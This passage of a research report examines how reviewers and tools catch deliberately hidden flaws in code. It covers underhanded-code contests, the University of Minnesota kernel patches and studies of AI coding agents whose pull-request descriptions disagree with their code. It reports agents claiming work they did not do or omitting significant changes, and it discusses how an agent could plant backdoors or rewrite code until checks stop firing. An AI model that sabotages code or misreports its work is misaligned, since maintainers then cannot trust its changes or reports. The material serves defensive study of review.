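Behaviour after installation mattered less in these cases than in XZ Utils, where slow logins led to the discovery. After StepSecurity had found the malware, Sharma confirmed what it did by running one altered Python installer under network monitoring. The installer contacted blockchain servers within seconds and then downloaded a separate programming environment. It had no reason to do either. The same monitoring on a project's build server could have been the first to detect the malware, regardless of the commit message.

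The wording of a description did not expose the attack in any of these accounts. The Linux case comes closest, because the message lacked a pointer that software normally added, but the checksum comparison had already flagged the file. In the PHP case, Voříšek asked about a line of code. A title like "Fix typo" may make an unexpected line stand out more once somebody opens the diff, though nobody involved described it that way.

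These attacks were all intrusions, so their lessons apply only partly to coding agents. An authorised agent pushes from its own account, with a valid signature if the project requires one, and its changes appear in all the expected logs. The identity checks and the comparison of records would not catch a backdoor from such an agent, so the project would have to find it in the diff or in how the program behaves when it runs.

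## Contests for malicious code that looks innocent

Since 2004, programmers have held contests to write underhanded code, which is malicious code that looks innocent to a reviewer. The security researcher David Wheeler (2021) described it on a mailing list as "easy to understand WRONGLY". The reader follows it easily but misunderstands what it does. Obfuscated code, by contrast, is so plainly hard to read that a reviewer can reject it for that reason alone.

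### The Underhanded C Contest

Daniel Horn ran the earliest known contest, Obfuscated V, in autumn 2004. Entrants wrote short programs that appeared to count votes correctly but miscounted them, in some cases only on election day. Scott Craver, a professor of information security at Binghamton University, then started the Underhanded C Contest, which ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. Its *FAQ* explains that the election-day bugs had impressed him because a bug that appears on a single day will escape testing. C suits such a contest because it lets a program overwrite its own memory by mistake, which gives entrants many places to hide a flaw.

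Each contest set a simple programming task with a secret malicious requirement. Under the rules of the Underhanded C Contest (2015), judges gave more points to short, readable programs that still looked innocent with syntax highlighting, and to flaws that could pass for honest mistakes once discovered. Entrants explained the trick in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code without help, though the judges knew that every program contained a trick.

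Entrants in the 2008 Underhanded C Contest had to write code that blacked out parts of an image but secretly left some of the hidden content recoverable. John Meacham won against a field of over 100 entries with a 55-line program. It overwrote each blacked-out pixel's value with zeros but kept the same number of digits, so bright and dark pixels could still be told apart. The judges called the code "extremely simple, innocent, obvious, and wrong".

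The 2014 challenge asked for surveillance code, for a service like Twitter, that would tip off the person under surveillance. Craver (2015), in *2014 Winners*, recalls staring at one very short entry, by Domenico Andriole, without finding the bug. The bug was in another part of the program, which fetched the user's profile picture from a web address. A user who could watch requests to that address would notice the visit. The comments at the top of the file accurately mentioned the download, which was the step that leaked the secret, but Craver, an expert looking for a trick, still passed over them.

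The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce the risk from nuclear and other weapons, sponsored the 2015 contest. In the contest's scenario, two countries had agreed to destroy warheads, and inspectors needed a program to confirm that each warhead contained real nuclear material without revealing its design. The program had to compare a radiation scan with a reference pattern and answer yes or no. Entrants had to make it accept a fake warhead under conditions that the cheating country could arrange.

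Over 40 people entered. Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, reports that about a third of the entries used the same flaw, an undefined arithmetic result that the final comparison did not catch. Most of these missed the short list. Some left out a safety check that experienced C programmers look for, and others needed contrived conditions or assumed that the cheating country could tamper with the input.

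Linus Åkesson won with a mismatch of data types that made a number take up different amounts of memory in two files. The rest of his program compared two scans in a standard way, and Craver thought a reader who missed the mismatch would find nothing else suspicious. In the readme, Åkesson counts 66 lines of code in three files and warns that the official documentation "may or may not be misleading". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* adds that no standards existed for writing or reviewing arms-control software.

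### Contests in other languages

Newer languages rule out many of the memory errors that C allows, but programmers have found other ways to hide malicious code. Solidity is a language for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often handle money. Entrants in its 2022 contest had to write an exchange that looks fair but can be manipulated, and 18 of the 19 submissions were eligible (Solidity, 2022). The security firm ChainSecurity traces the winning entry's flaw to the order in which the program evaluates parts of an expression, which the language leaves undefined.

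The judges of an earlier round praised an entry that exploited people's trust in the word "audited" (Solidity, 2020). The owner of an upgradable contract can replace the code after the audit, so the audit means little unless someone also checks every upgrade. The judges were less impressed by an entry built on a compiler bug, because the code needed to exploit it "would raise eyebrows".

Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, surveyed these contests for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. In a 2015 JavaScript contest, more than one entrant disguised odd code with a comment linking to a programmers' help site. Peter Jaric, who announced the winner, thought this was clever and found it "easier to skip over code that has a good comment above it". This is one reader's impression, but a misleading change description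 would rely on the same effect. Wheeler also covers a contest for cryptographic code, where many winners exploited technical weaknesses in the cryptography. He concludes that only specialists can review such code properly.

### How far the results carry over

Craver's failure to find Andriole's bug shows that visual inspection can fail on a short program even when the reader is an expert and expects a trick. This one case doesn't show how often inspection fails, and the contest pages describe the best entries at length but don't report how many tricks the judges found before opening the explanations. In separate experiments, researchers have measured how often inspection by ordinary reviewers fails.

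Hiding malicious code in a real project is harder than in a contest in some ways and easier in others. The attacker has to get past tests and perhaps several reviewers, and the change has to fit code that other people wrote and know well, whereas a contest entrant writes the whole program and can design it around the flaw. But a contest judge reads about 60 lines knowing that something is wrong with them, while a maintainer may have to read thousands of lines with no particular reason to be suspicious.

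The entrants were also volunteers with months to work on one short program. Few attackers would put that much work into a single change, but a coding agent could produce and compare many versions with little effort. AI developers now test whether their models can write hidden flaws.

### Wheeler's test of five countermeasures

Wheeler had found no evidence that anyone had measured defences against underhanded code, so he tried some on the entries to Obfuscated V. The contest site had published 41 programs. He excluded one that counted votes correctly, leaving 40, including two of his own. He located the lines responsible for each miscount, looked for common patterns and picked five simple countermeasures.

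The table shows how many programs each of the five countermeasures would have exposed. The last column, counted from Wheeler's entry-by-entry results, includes only programs that none of the other four would have exposed.

| Countermeasure | How Wheeler assessed it | Programs exposed | Exposed by this one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on many of the compiler's warnings | Ran the compiler on every program | 15 | 7 |
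| Restrict macros, shorthand that the compiler expands into other code | Judged from the code | 9 | 5 |
| Ban names containing letters that look like digits | Judged from the code | 8 | 6 |
| Run the program under Address Sanitizer, which detects memory errors | Predicted, without running it on every program | 5 | 2 |
| Colour the code and reformat comments, so that code cannot hide in them | Judged from the code | 2 | 1 |

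Together the five would have exposed 30 of the 40 programs. A compiler warning about misleading indentation should have caught one more, but the warning had a bug, which Wheeler reported. He thought six of the remaining nine looked odd enough to make a reviewer investigate. The last three would have gone undetected. One processed only part of a list, another converted data to the wrong type, and the third tested for the same letter twice. Wheeler believes extra compiler warnings could catch flaws like these.

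The 75% figure has weaknesses. Wheeler chose the countermeasures after studying the programs, though he says he only wanted to show that simple checks can often work. The compiler actually flagged 15 programs, and the other 15 depend on his judgement of what a rule or tool would have done. He reports no trial on honest code, so the rate of false alarms is unknown, and developers tend to ignore a check that raises too many. Many entries also triggered correct warnings about unrelated mistakes, but he did not count these as detections because a developer could fix those mistakes and leave the malicious flaw in place.

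Another limit is that the entrants had no reason to avoid these particular checks. An attacker who knew about the checks, or a coding agent with access to the project's build tools, could run the same compiler first and rewrite the code until the warnings stopped. Wheeler's answer is to publish some countermeasures and keep the details of others private. He argues that the attacker still has a hard job, because the code must do one specific wrong thing while appearing to do the right one.

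Wheeler's table also suggests that the code that best fools people differs from the code that best evades tools. The contest's organisers scored each entry out of ten, favouring programs that looked correct. Eight of the 40 scored at least 6.0. The countermeasures would have exposed seven of those eight, and Wheeler considered the other one suspicious. The three entries that would have evaded the countermeasures scored only 5.3, 4.3 and 3.7. The number of entries is small, but the results support using tools alongside human readers, since each can catch code that the other misses.

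Wheeler notes that good tests would also have exposed 31 of the programs, which could give wrong totals on any day. The other nine cheated only on a particular date.

People who knew that a program was malicious did not always find the right line. Wheeler found that the organisers' published explanations were wrong, misleading or incomplete for four entries. Three of these were mostly problems of record-keeping or wording. In the fourth, the organisers blamed a letter swapped for a digit. The program did contain that swap, but its miscount came mainly from an arithmetic operation elsewhere. A reviewer who finds one suspicious detail may stop looking and ask for a correction that leaves the real flaw in place.

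Wheeler recommends collecting more samples, working out which countermeasures defeat which tricks, and building the best countermeasures into widely used compilers. Until then, he advises reviewers to consider his short list wherever the risk is high. He also suggests training reviewers on known examples, because he found the tricks easier to spot as he went along, though he admits this may be because the hardest programs came first.

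His longer list of 15 possible countermeasures includes allowing only an approved set of characters in source files, which looks more important now than it did in 2020. Schneier's *Hiding Vulnerabilities in Source Code* reports a 2021 finding that special characters can make people and the compiler read the same file differently. A strict version of the rule would block that trick and would also have flagged the invisible characters in the GlassWorm attacks.

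### Why intent is hard to prove

The contest's rules reward deniability because a real attacker would want it. *Attack by Compiler* (2013), a post on the blog of the C analysis tool Frama-C, compares two ways of putting a backdoor into a widely used compiler. Someone caught adding a crude backdoor loses credibility and the right to make changes, while someone caught adding an underhanded one may keep both and can try again.

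A saboteur can plausibly call a flaw an accident because honest programmers make the same errors. Wheeler found that many of the vote-counting programs relied on well-known mistakes, such as confusing two similar operators. Misleading indentation hid the flaw in one program and also featured in "goto fail", a serious vulnerability that passed review at Apple. Such a flaw is therefore weak evidence of whether the programmer was honest. Honest mistakes are also far more common than sabotage, so a reviewer who treated every such flaw as an attack would mostly accuse innocent people.

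Clumsy code can help the attacker. In 2009 the judges of the Underhanded C Contest gave extra points for flaws that were "plausibly deniable as a newbie coding mistake". They admired a runner-up whose needlessly complicated comparison looked "just amateurish enough" to suggest inexperience. A maintainer who saw that code in a pull request might take the flaw for an honest mistake, explain it to the author and thank them for fixing it.

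Proof that a flaw was deliberate therefore usually has to come from outside the flawed lines. On their own, the missing character in the Linux kernel and the stray full stop in XZ Utils could both have been typos.

A change description can provide some of this evidence, depending on what it claims. Someone submitting Åkesson's program could describe it as comparing two radiation scans. That would be false in the case that matters, but an honest description of a program with an undiscovered bug can be false in the same way, and a reviewer who missed the type mix-up would see no mismatch between the description and the code. Jia Tan's claim to have regenerated the test files from a constant seed is harder to excuse, because a person knows whether they did that. A false claim of this kind is weaker evidence of intent when it comes from a coding agent, since language models sometimes misreport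 their own work by mistake. A reviewer could check the agent's claim against a log of the commands it ran, but could not tell from the log whether a false claim was deliberate.

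## How well human reviewers find planted flaws

Reviewers on a working project usually have no warning that code contains a trick, unlike the judges of the underhanded-code contests. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) credits only "luck and manual review" with stopping the known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used open-source software. How much of that was luck depends on how often ordinary reviewers notice a planted flaw.

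### Reviewers who did not expect a security flaw

Researchers can measure how well reviewers find flaws by planting a flaw in code and asking developers to review it. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) had developers search a web application for security flaws. The flaws included SQL injection, in which a program pastes a user's input into a database command and so lets the user change the command. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes those developers' success as relatively low, even though they were looking for security flaws.

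Braz and colleagues tested developers who did not know the study was about security. They recruited people through forums, chat channels and social media for a study on improving code review, and kept 146 complete responses. Of the participants, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed a change of about 140 lines of Java in a program for managing employees' holidays. The change contained one of two security flaws, assigned at random. It also contained an ordinary bug, which the researchers used to check that participants were making an effort.

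The two security flaws were a SQL injection and a missing check that let a user benefit from entering a negative amount. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code had a vulnerability, without naming its type or location, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| Planted flaw | Reviewers | Found it at first | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
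| SQL injection | 80 | 52 | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked amount | 66 | 14 | 7 | 45 |

Braz and colleagues write that reviewers were seven times more likely to detect the SQL injection, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of reviewers who found it at first was about three times as high, at 65% against 21%.

Both flaws come from trusting outside input, but textbooks teach SQL injection by its visible pattern, and many participants called it common and easy to notice. The unchecked amount has no such pattern, so reviewers had to imagine how someone might abuse it. An attacker can choose the less familiar kind of flaw, so the 21% detection rate is the more relevant figure here. The rate might be even lower for disguised flaws, since the researchers had not disguised either one. But maintainers who know their own project may do better than these participants, who were reviewing unfamiliar code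 in return for a five-dollar donation to charity.

After the warning, a quarter of the 80 people who had missed their flaw found it. Most of those who then found the SQL injection said they had needed a reminder to think about security. No comparison group reread the code without a warning, so a second look may account for some of the gain. However, nobody found the ordinary bug on the second reading, which suggests that the warning changed what people were looking for. Eight participants who never found the unchecked amount had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The organisers of the vote-counting contest had made the same kind of mistake with one entry.

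Outside an experiment, reviewers probably read code more as participants did in the first reading than in the second. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and most did not immediately mention security when describing what they focus on in a review. In the earlier experiment, people who often reviewed code, or who thought about security while writing their own, were more likely to find the flaw. Years of professional experience made no significant difference.

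Braz and colleagues varied the flaw but not the description of the change, so their results don't measure how much a false description would lower these rates. The closest they came was the warning, a short, general remark about the code that changed what some reviewers noticed in lines they had already read. A message like "Update tests" could plausibly do the opposite and steer attention away from a flaw. An experiment that changed only the description, like those on AI reviewers, could test this.

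### The University of Minnesota patches

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, tested whether Linux kernel reviewers would catch planted flaws. The reviewers did not know they were part of an experiment. Each patch, which the researchers called a "hypocrite commit", was meant to fix a small, real bug while supplying the missing condition for a more serious one. Each was under five lines long, according to *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (Wu and Lu, 2020). The stated purpose of such a patch would be true but incomplete, as it was for some of Jia Tan's commits.

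The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, whose members are mostly senior kernel developers, audited the episode in May 2021 and traced five patches to two invented names. Lu (2021) quotes the audit in *Statement from UMN Computer Science & Engineering* and confirms its findings, adding only an email address it had missed.

| Sent in 2020 | Name used | The patch | First reply | What happened |
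|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | James Bond | An incomplete fix that the researchers call honest and unrelated to the study | None | Developers ignored it, having learned that the name was false |
| 9 August | James Bond | An invalid copy of an earlier submission, citing an automated bug-finding tool | 7 hours | Maintainers rejected it |
| 20 August | George Acosta | Meant to be flawed, but valid | 7 days | The maintainer merged it |
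| 20 August | George Acosta | Flawed | 4.5 hours | A reviewer saw that it was wrong and suggested corrections |
| 21 August | James Bond | Flawed | 6 days | The maintainer found it incorrect, and the sender apologised |

The merged patch was harmless because the researchers had misunderstood how that part of the kernel works. Kernel developers still asked for its removal later, since the project does not accept anonymous contributions. The patch of 9 August is the clearest attempt to win trust by appealing to authority in a description. It failed because the maintainers recognised the change, a copy of a bad patch that had already inspired a conference talk.

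Wu and Lu had given a different account in December 2020. They described a procedure of revealing the flaw as soon as a maintainer indicated approval, and wrote that in all three cases the maintainers then agreed not to go ahead with the patch. According to the audit, the maintainers had themselves judged the three invalid patches to be wrong. Wu and Lu also wrote that their patches had helped to fix three real bugs, but the board found that one sender had ignored a reviewer's suggested corrections and submitted nothing more in that area.

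The researchers' claim that no flawed patch entered the kernel is true, but only because the one patch that maintainers merged was sound. The withdrawn paper had presented that patch as incorrect, and the board could not tell why. Lu later stated, incorrectly, that all four of the study's patches were stopped during review.

The board concluded that the kernel's review process had worked as intended, but three patches are too few to give much confidence in that. If reviewers missed half of all such patches, they would still catch three in a row one time in eight. Reviewers can also refuse a patch without finding the flaw hidden in it. According to destinyland's Slashdot post *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, which quotes LWN, developers refused all three buggy patches, but not always because of the planted bug. A corrected version of a patch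 refused for another reason might have kept the bug. The senders were also strangers, one of them with an implausible name, whereas Jia Tan had a two-year record of good work.

The audit provides better evidence about review than these few patches do. Researchers at the university had contributed roughly 400 other bug fixes since 2018, and the board's members and other kernel developers re-examined a total of 435 commits. They found that 349 were correct and 39 were wrong and still needed fixing. Developers had already reverted or fixed another 25 without suspecting anybody. So about one commit in seven had passed review with a mistake in it, and the 39 had stayed in the kernel for months or years.

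Not all of these mistakes would have been security holes, and the rate may be unusual because much of this work came from experimental bug-finding research. The university says its researchers submitted these patches in good faith, and the board did not dispute this. Still, a deliberate flaw of the same size and kind would have had the same chance of passing review. Finding the mistakes took a large second effort. Tom's Hardware's *Linux 5.13 Release Candidate 3 Fixes 37 Patches From Banned University* reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, thanked more than 80 developers for helping.

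The re-review began with a misjudgement. In April 2021 another researcher at the university sent the kernel some poor patches from an experimental analysis tool. Kroah-Hartman took them for a continuation of the experiment, asked other maintainers to reject everything from the university, and started reverting its earlier work. People whom the researchers had already deceived once could not tell incompetence from sabotage by reading the code. Lu's statement says the new patches were poor but sent in good faith, and LWN, as destinyland quotes it, also concluded that the experiment had not resumed. In *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, a reply from a member of the board, Cook (2021) concedes that a message from Kroah-Hartman should have separated deliberate flaws from accidental ones.

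Before the kernel developers objected to the study, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two colleagues had written to the chairs of the conference that accepted the paper. In their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, they complained that the researchers had experimented on people with no sign of approval from an ethics board. They also worried about exploitable code in critical software, extra work for overburdened maintainers, and lasting damage to trust between academics and open-source developers. The conference's reviewers had missed or discounted these concerns, and Corbet (2021), in *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper*, notes that their scores put the paper in the top 5% of submissions.

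Wu and Lu replied that they were studying a process, not people, and that their university's ethics board had agreed when they eventually asked it. In a later apology, reproduced in AskWoody's *Linux banned University of Minnesota for sending buggy patches*, they said they hadn't asked the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout for the patches.

Warning reviewers does affect the result, as Braz and colleagues' experiment shows. But they also hid the purpose of their study, and they still obtained consent to take part and showed everyone the flaw at the end. When Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew their paper on 26 April, they wrote that they should have first gone to the community's leaders, who could have approved the goals and methods. The board's own complaint was mostly about reviewers' and maintainers' time, which is the resource in shortest supply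 according to the audit. One maintainer had patiently tried to teach a beginner who did not exist.

### Review when agents write most of the code

Reviewers' time is scarcer now that coding agents produce so much to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, and the average active developer was opening 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

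The company could not increase review at the same pace. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of all pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
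| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer continued to leave comments on about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers may have a fixed amount of attention for close reading and approve the rest without it. But an approval without comments doesn't always mean neglect, because a reviewer can read a diff carefully and find nothing to say. Better code would also attract fewer comments.

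The same trend appears outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% for those without. A saboteur would gain little by disguising an agent's work as a person's, since both now receive far fewer comments per line than before.

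In the study by He and colleagues, reviewers did not appear laxer with AI-written code in particular. The researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, pull requests labelled as AI's work received about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. They were no less likely to have a human reviewer. The label was the company's own and was not assigned at random, so harder tasks might explain the extra time. The decline in scrutiny seems to come from the volume of work and the company's decision to send much of it to automated review, which affected everyone's code.

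*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports less reassuring findings from open source. Most pull requests that combined human and AI work closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code submitted about two-thirds of these requests, and they got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. When people wrote pull requests without AI, outsiders waited longer than core members. These are correlations, and outsiders may be sending simpler changes. But projects have good reason to look harder at code from people they don't know, and they seem to do so less when AI is involved.

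Reviewers also use AI to cope with the load. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of developers, backed by interviews, in which 79% had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% had used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. A reviewer may then read an AI tool's explanation of an AI agent's change. If the tool based its explanation on the agent's description, the two will agree even when both are wrong.

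Reviewers may still doubt what they read. In the same survey, 89% checked whether the AI comments on pull requests they reviewed were valid. One participant described opening the code that a comment referred to and reaching an independent conclusion. This habit protects against wrong comments, but it doesn't help with a flaw that no comment mentions. A survey also can't establish whether fluent explanations make people less careful, because people who have been misled won't know to report it.

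### Why a steady revert rate is weak evidence

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the thinner review did no visible harm. The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because it caused trouble) fell slightly across the company. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. A manager could conclude from these figures that the lost human review had been unnecessary.

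That may be partly right for ordinary bugs. He and colleagues treat the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the figures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The figures are close to useless for hidden flaws, because somebody has to notice a problem before reverting the change. A good backdoor leaves the program working normally, so users have nothing to complain about and the tests still pass.

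Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes and reverts 200 of them because they broke something, a revert rate of 2%. If five other changes contain backdoors that nobody finds, the rate is still 2%. If people find and revert all five, the rate rises to 2.05%. That increase is too small to distinguish from normal monthly variation, so the rate can't show whether the company caught every backdoor or none.

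Weaker review can lower the revert rate, because when fewer people read the code, they find fewer mistakes to undo. Some reverts happen because a colleague reads the code after the merge and sees a mistake, as happened with the first PHP backdoor. Mistakes can also go unnoticed for a long time, as they did in the 39 faulty Minnesota commits. Anyone counting reverts in March 2021 would have listed all 39 as successes, and they stopped counting as successes only because suspicious developers went back and read them.

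To measure how many hidden flaws its reviewers catch, a company would have to plant some, as Braz and colleagues did, and count how many they find. It would need the reviewers' consent to occasional tests and a reliable way to remove any undetected planted flaws before release.

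## How often AI agents' descriptions disagree with their code

The more often coding agents misdescribe their work by mistake, the less any one mismatch between a description and its diff suggests sabotage. In January 2026, Gong and colleagues published a study of 23,247 pull requests by five agents, in which they rated 406 descriptions (1.7%) as highly inconsistent with the code. The pull requests came from open-source projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, and maintainers had already merged or closed all of them. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026), which draws on the same collection, dates the agent pull requests in it from December 2024 to July 2025. Agents have changed a great deal since then, so the rate may not hold for current ones.

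### How the mismatch score works

Gong and colleagues could not read every diff closely, so they scored each description automatically. The score has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

- Scope: whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed.
- File types: whether the agent changed the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests or documentation.
- Task type: whether the wording fits the kind of task, such as a bug fix or a new feature.

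File types carry the most weight because they are the easiest part to verify:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

A score below 0.61 counts as a high mismatch. Suppose an agent writes that it fixed a date parser and added tests, but it changed no test files. With made-up values of 0.8 for scope, 0 for file types and 1 for task type, the score is 0.24 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.54, which is a high mismatch. Any description that gets 0 for file types is a high mismatch, because the other two parts add up to 0.6 at most.

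The score penalizes omissions much less. For example, the agent that changed two test files and a line of the build file under the message "Update tests" would get full marks for file types, because it did change tests. It would lose no points for the build file, because the message doesn't mention one. With 0.7 for scope and 1 for the other two parts, its score would be 0.91. A long unexplained addition would lower the scope part, but a one-line backdoor might not.

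Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand as aligned, partly aligned or misaligned, to set the cut-off and check the score. They counted the partly aligned ones as aligned, so the score was meant to find only clear mismatches. About three in four of the descriptions it flagged were misaligned (a precision of 0.742), and it found just over half of the misaligned descriptions (a recall of 0.548). Judging from the published ratios, 42 of the 600 descriptions were misaligned, and the score flagged 31, 23 of them correctly.

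The true rate is probably above 1.7%. If the same precision and recall held for the whole collection, about 550 descriptions, or 2.4%, would be misaligned. But the researchers chose the sample to cover the full range of scores, so it contains about three times the normal share of low-scoring descriptions, which makes recall look higher than it would be in ordinary use. Of the 569 sampled descriptions that the score did not flag, 19 were misaligned. If the same proportion of unflagged descriptions were misaligned across the whole collection, the total rate would be about 4.6%. A rate between 2% and 5% fits the evidence better than 1.7%, and it still excludes partly aligned descriptions.

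### Which agents and which kinds of mismatch

The rate varied about twentyfold between agents. The last column of the table is calculated from the acceptance rates that Gong and colleagues report.

| Agent | Pull requests | High mismatch | Rate | Mismatched and merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 | 8.7% | 8 |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 | 4.5% | 21 |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 | 0.9% | 1 |
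| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 | 0.8% | 80 |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 | 0.4% | 5 |

Copilot wrote 12% of the pull requests but accounts for 58% of the mismatches. Claude Code's rate is based on two cases, so it could easily have been several times higher or zero. Writing style may explain some of the differences between agents, because the scope part of the score depends on the description's length. But it doesn't explain Copilot's high rate, since *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) describes Copilot as one of the wordier agents.

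Mismatches were most common in routine maintenance ("chore" pull requests), at 4.0%, and in refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, at 3.5%. The rate was 1.0% for tests and documentation. Attackers have also favoured maintenance as a disguise, as with the worm that labelled its commits "chore: update dependencies". Honest agents produce more mismatches in maintenance requests, so a mismatch there is harder to read as a warning.

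Gong and colleagues manually classified 432 pull requests with partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by type of mismatch. The most common type, at 45.4%, was a description that claimed changes the agent had not made. In another 22.0%, the description left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was placeholder or boilerplate text. Five rarer types made up the rest.

In 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches, the description claimed work that was missing from the code. Many of these may have been abandoned drafts, where the agent opened a pull request with a plan and stopped before writing the code. Gong and colleagues suggest that reviewers look for phrases such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) and "I'm starting to work on it".

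A description that claims a change the agent didn't make can still do harm. For example, a reviewer who reads that the agent added a check on users' input may not verify that the check exists. But a hidden backdoor needs extra code, so its closest non-malicious equivalent is a description that leaves out significant changes. This was the most common type of mismatch for Cursor (52.8% of its mismatches), Devin (41.0%) and Codex (41.9%), and for refactoring tasks (40.5%). Refactoring often touches many files but is supposed to change nothing important, so a reviewer has a lot of code to read and little reason to expect a surprise in it.

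### What maintainers did with the mismatched requests

Maintainers merged 28.3% of the high-mismatch requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. Most of this gap comes from Copilot, so it doesn't show that reviewers notice false descriptions and reject them. Maintainers merged eight of Copilot's 234 mismatched requests, but they would have rejected an unfinished draft regardless of its description. For the other four agents together, maintainers merged 107 of 172 mismatched requests, or 62%, compared with about 82% of the rest. For Cursor and Devin individually, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

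Gong and colleagues found that the link between mismatch and rejection remained after they adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. This is still a correlation, and poor code could explain the rejections. An agent that loses track of its task may write both poor code and a poor description, and a maintainer could reject the code without noticing the mismatch.

The review records contain little evidence that people argued over the descriptions. Mismatched pull requests received fewer reviews on average (0.42 against 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 against 0.64), though both effect sizes were very small. The mismatched requests that maintainers merged took longer, an average of 55.8 hours against 16.0. Gong and colleagues count the difference as about 40 wasted hours per request, but a pull request can wait that long without anyone working on it.

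Maintainers merged about 115 pull requests that the score had flagged. Given the score's measured precision, perhaps 85 of them had clearly wrong descriptions. Some maintainers may have noticed the error and merged anyway because the code was good. That is a sensible decision about the code, but it leaves a false description in the project's history.

### Why similar text is not the same as honest text

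*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) used the same collection to measure how closely agents' descriptions resemble their code, and its results look more favourable to the agents. It compared descriptions with diffs for 24,014 merged agent pull requests and 5,081 merged human ones. The comparison used embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. With CodeBERT, a common embedding model, the average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people.

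These high scores are weak evidence that the descriptions are accurate. The lowest score for any agent request was 0.72, and half of all agent requests scored between 0.91 and 0.96. Because the range is so narrow, a score of 0.94 could be close to what any description of software would get when compared with any code. Ogenrwot and Businge do not report pairing descriptions with the wrong diffs, which would have shown how low a real mismatch scores. They also looked only at merged requests, which excludes most of the mismatches that Gong and colleagues found.

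Pham and Ghaleb measured similarity in samples of 647 agent pull requests and 571 human ones, drawn from 33,596 and 6,618. For whole pull requests, the median was 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people. For single commits, agents scored higher, at 0.72 against 0.68. They conclude that agents describe individual steps well but are worse than people at summarizing a whole change.

The pull request figure measures how closely the description matches the commit messages, not the code. The same agent usually wrote the description and the commit messages, so repeating a false statement in both raises the similarity. For the commit figure, Pham and Ghaleb had a language model write a message from the diff, then compared it with the real one. This comparison reflects the code only as far as the model understood it. If the model missed a disguised flaw, its message would describe the change as harmless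 and would closely match an agent's message that did the same.

Gong and colleagues tested an embedding method on their 600 hand-labelled pull requests, and it did badly. They report an F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.150 for the embedding method and 0.630 for their own score. The embedding method flagged 60% of pull requests in the full collection, and only about one in twelve of its flags in the labelled sample was correct. Flagging requests at random would have been correct about one time in fourteen, because 7% of the sample was misaligned.

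This failure occurred because embeddings mostly capture subject matter. "Add a limit on login attempts" and "Remove the limit on login attempts" share nearly all their words, so both resemble the same diff, even though one is the opposite of what the change does. An accurate message can also bear little resemblance to the code, because it gives the reason for a change while the code contains only the mechanics. The embedding model in this test was small, and a larger one might do better, but a measure of resemblance would still give high scores to false descriptions that stay on topic.

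Gong and colleagues' own score has a related weakness, because it would have passed Jia Tan's message "Tests: Add a few test files". The message mentioned tests, accompanied new test files and fitted the task, so it would have got full marks on two of the score's three parts. Those two parts add up to 0.7, which is enough to pass regardless of the third part, scope.

### False claims of finished work

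A description can match its diff and still mislead about whether the code works. Checking a claim that all the tests pass requires a record of what the agent ran. Several newer studies had this record because they used logs of whole working sessions. Many of these logs come from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of about 6,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents.

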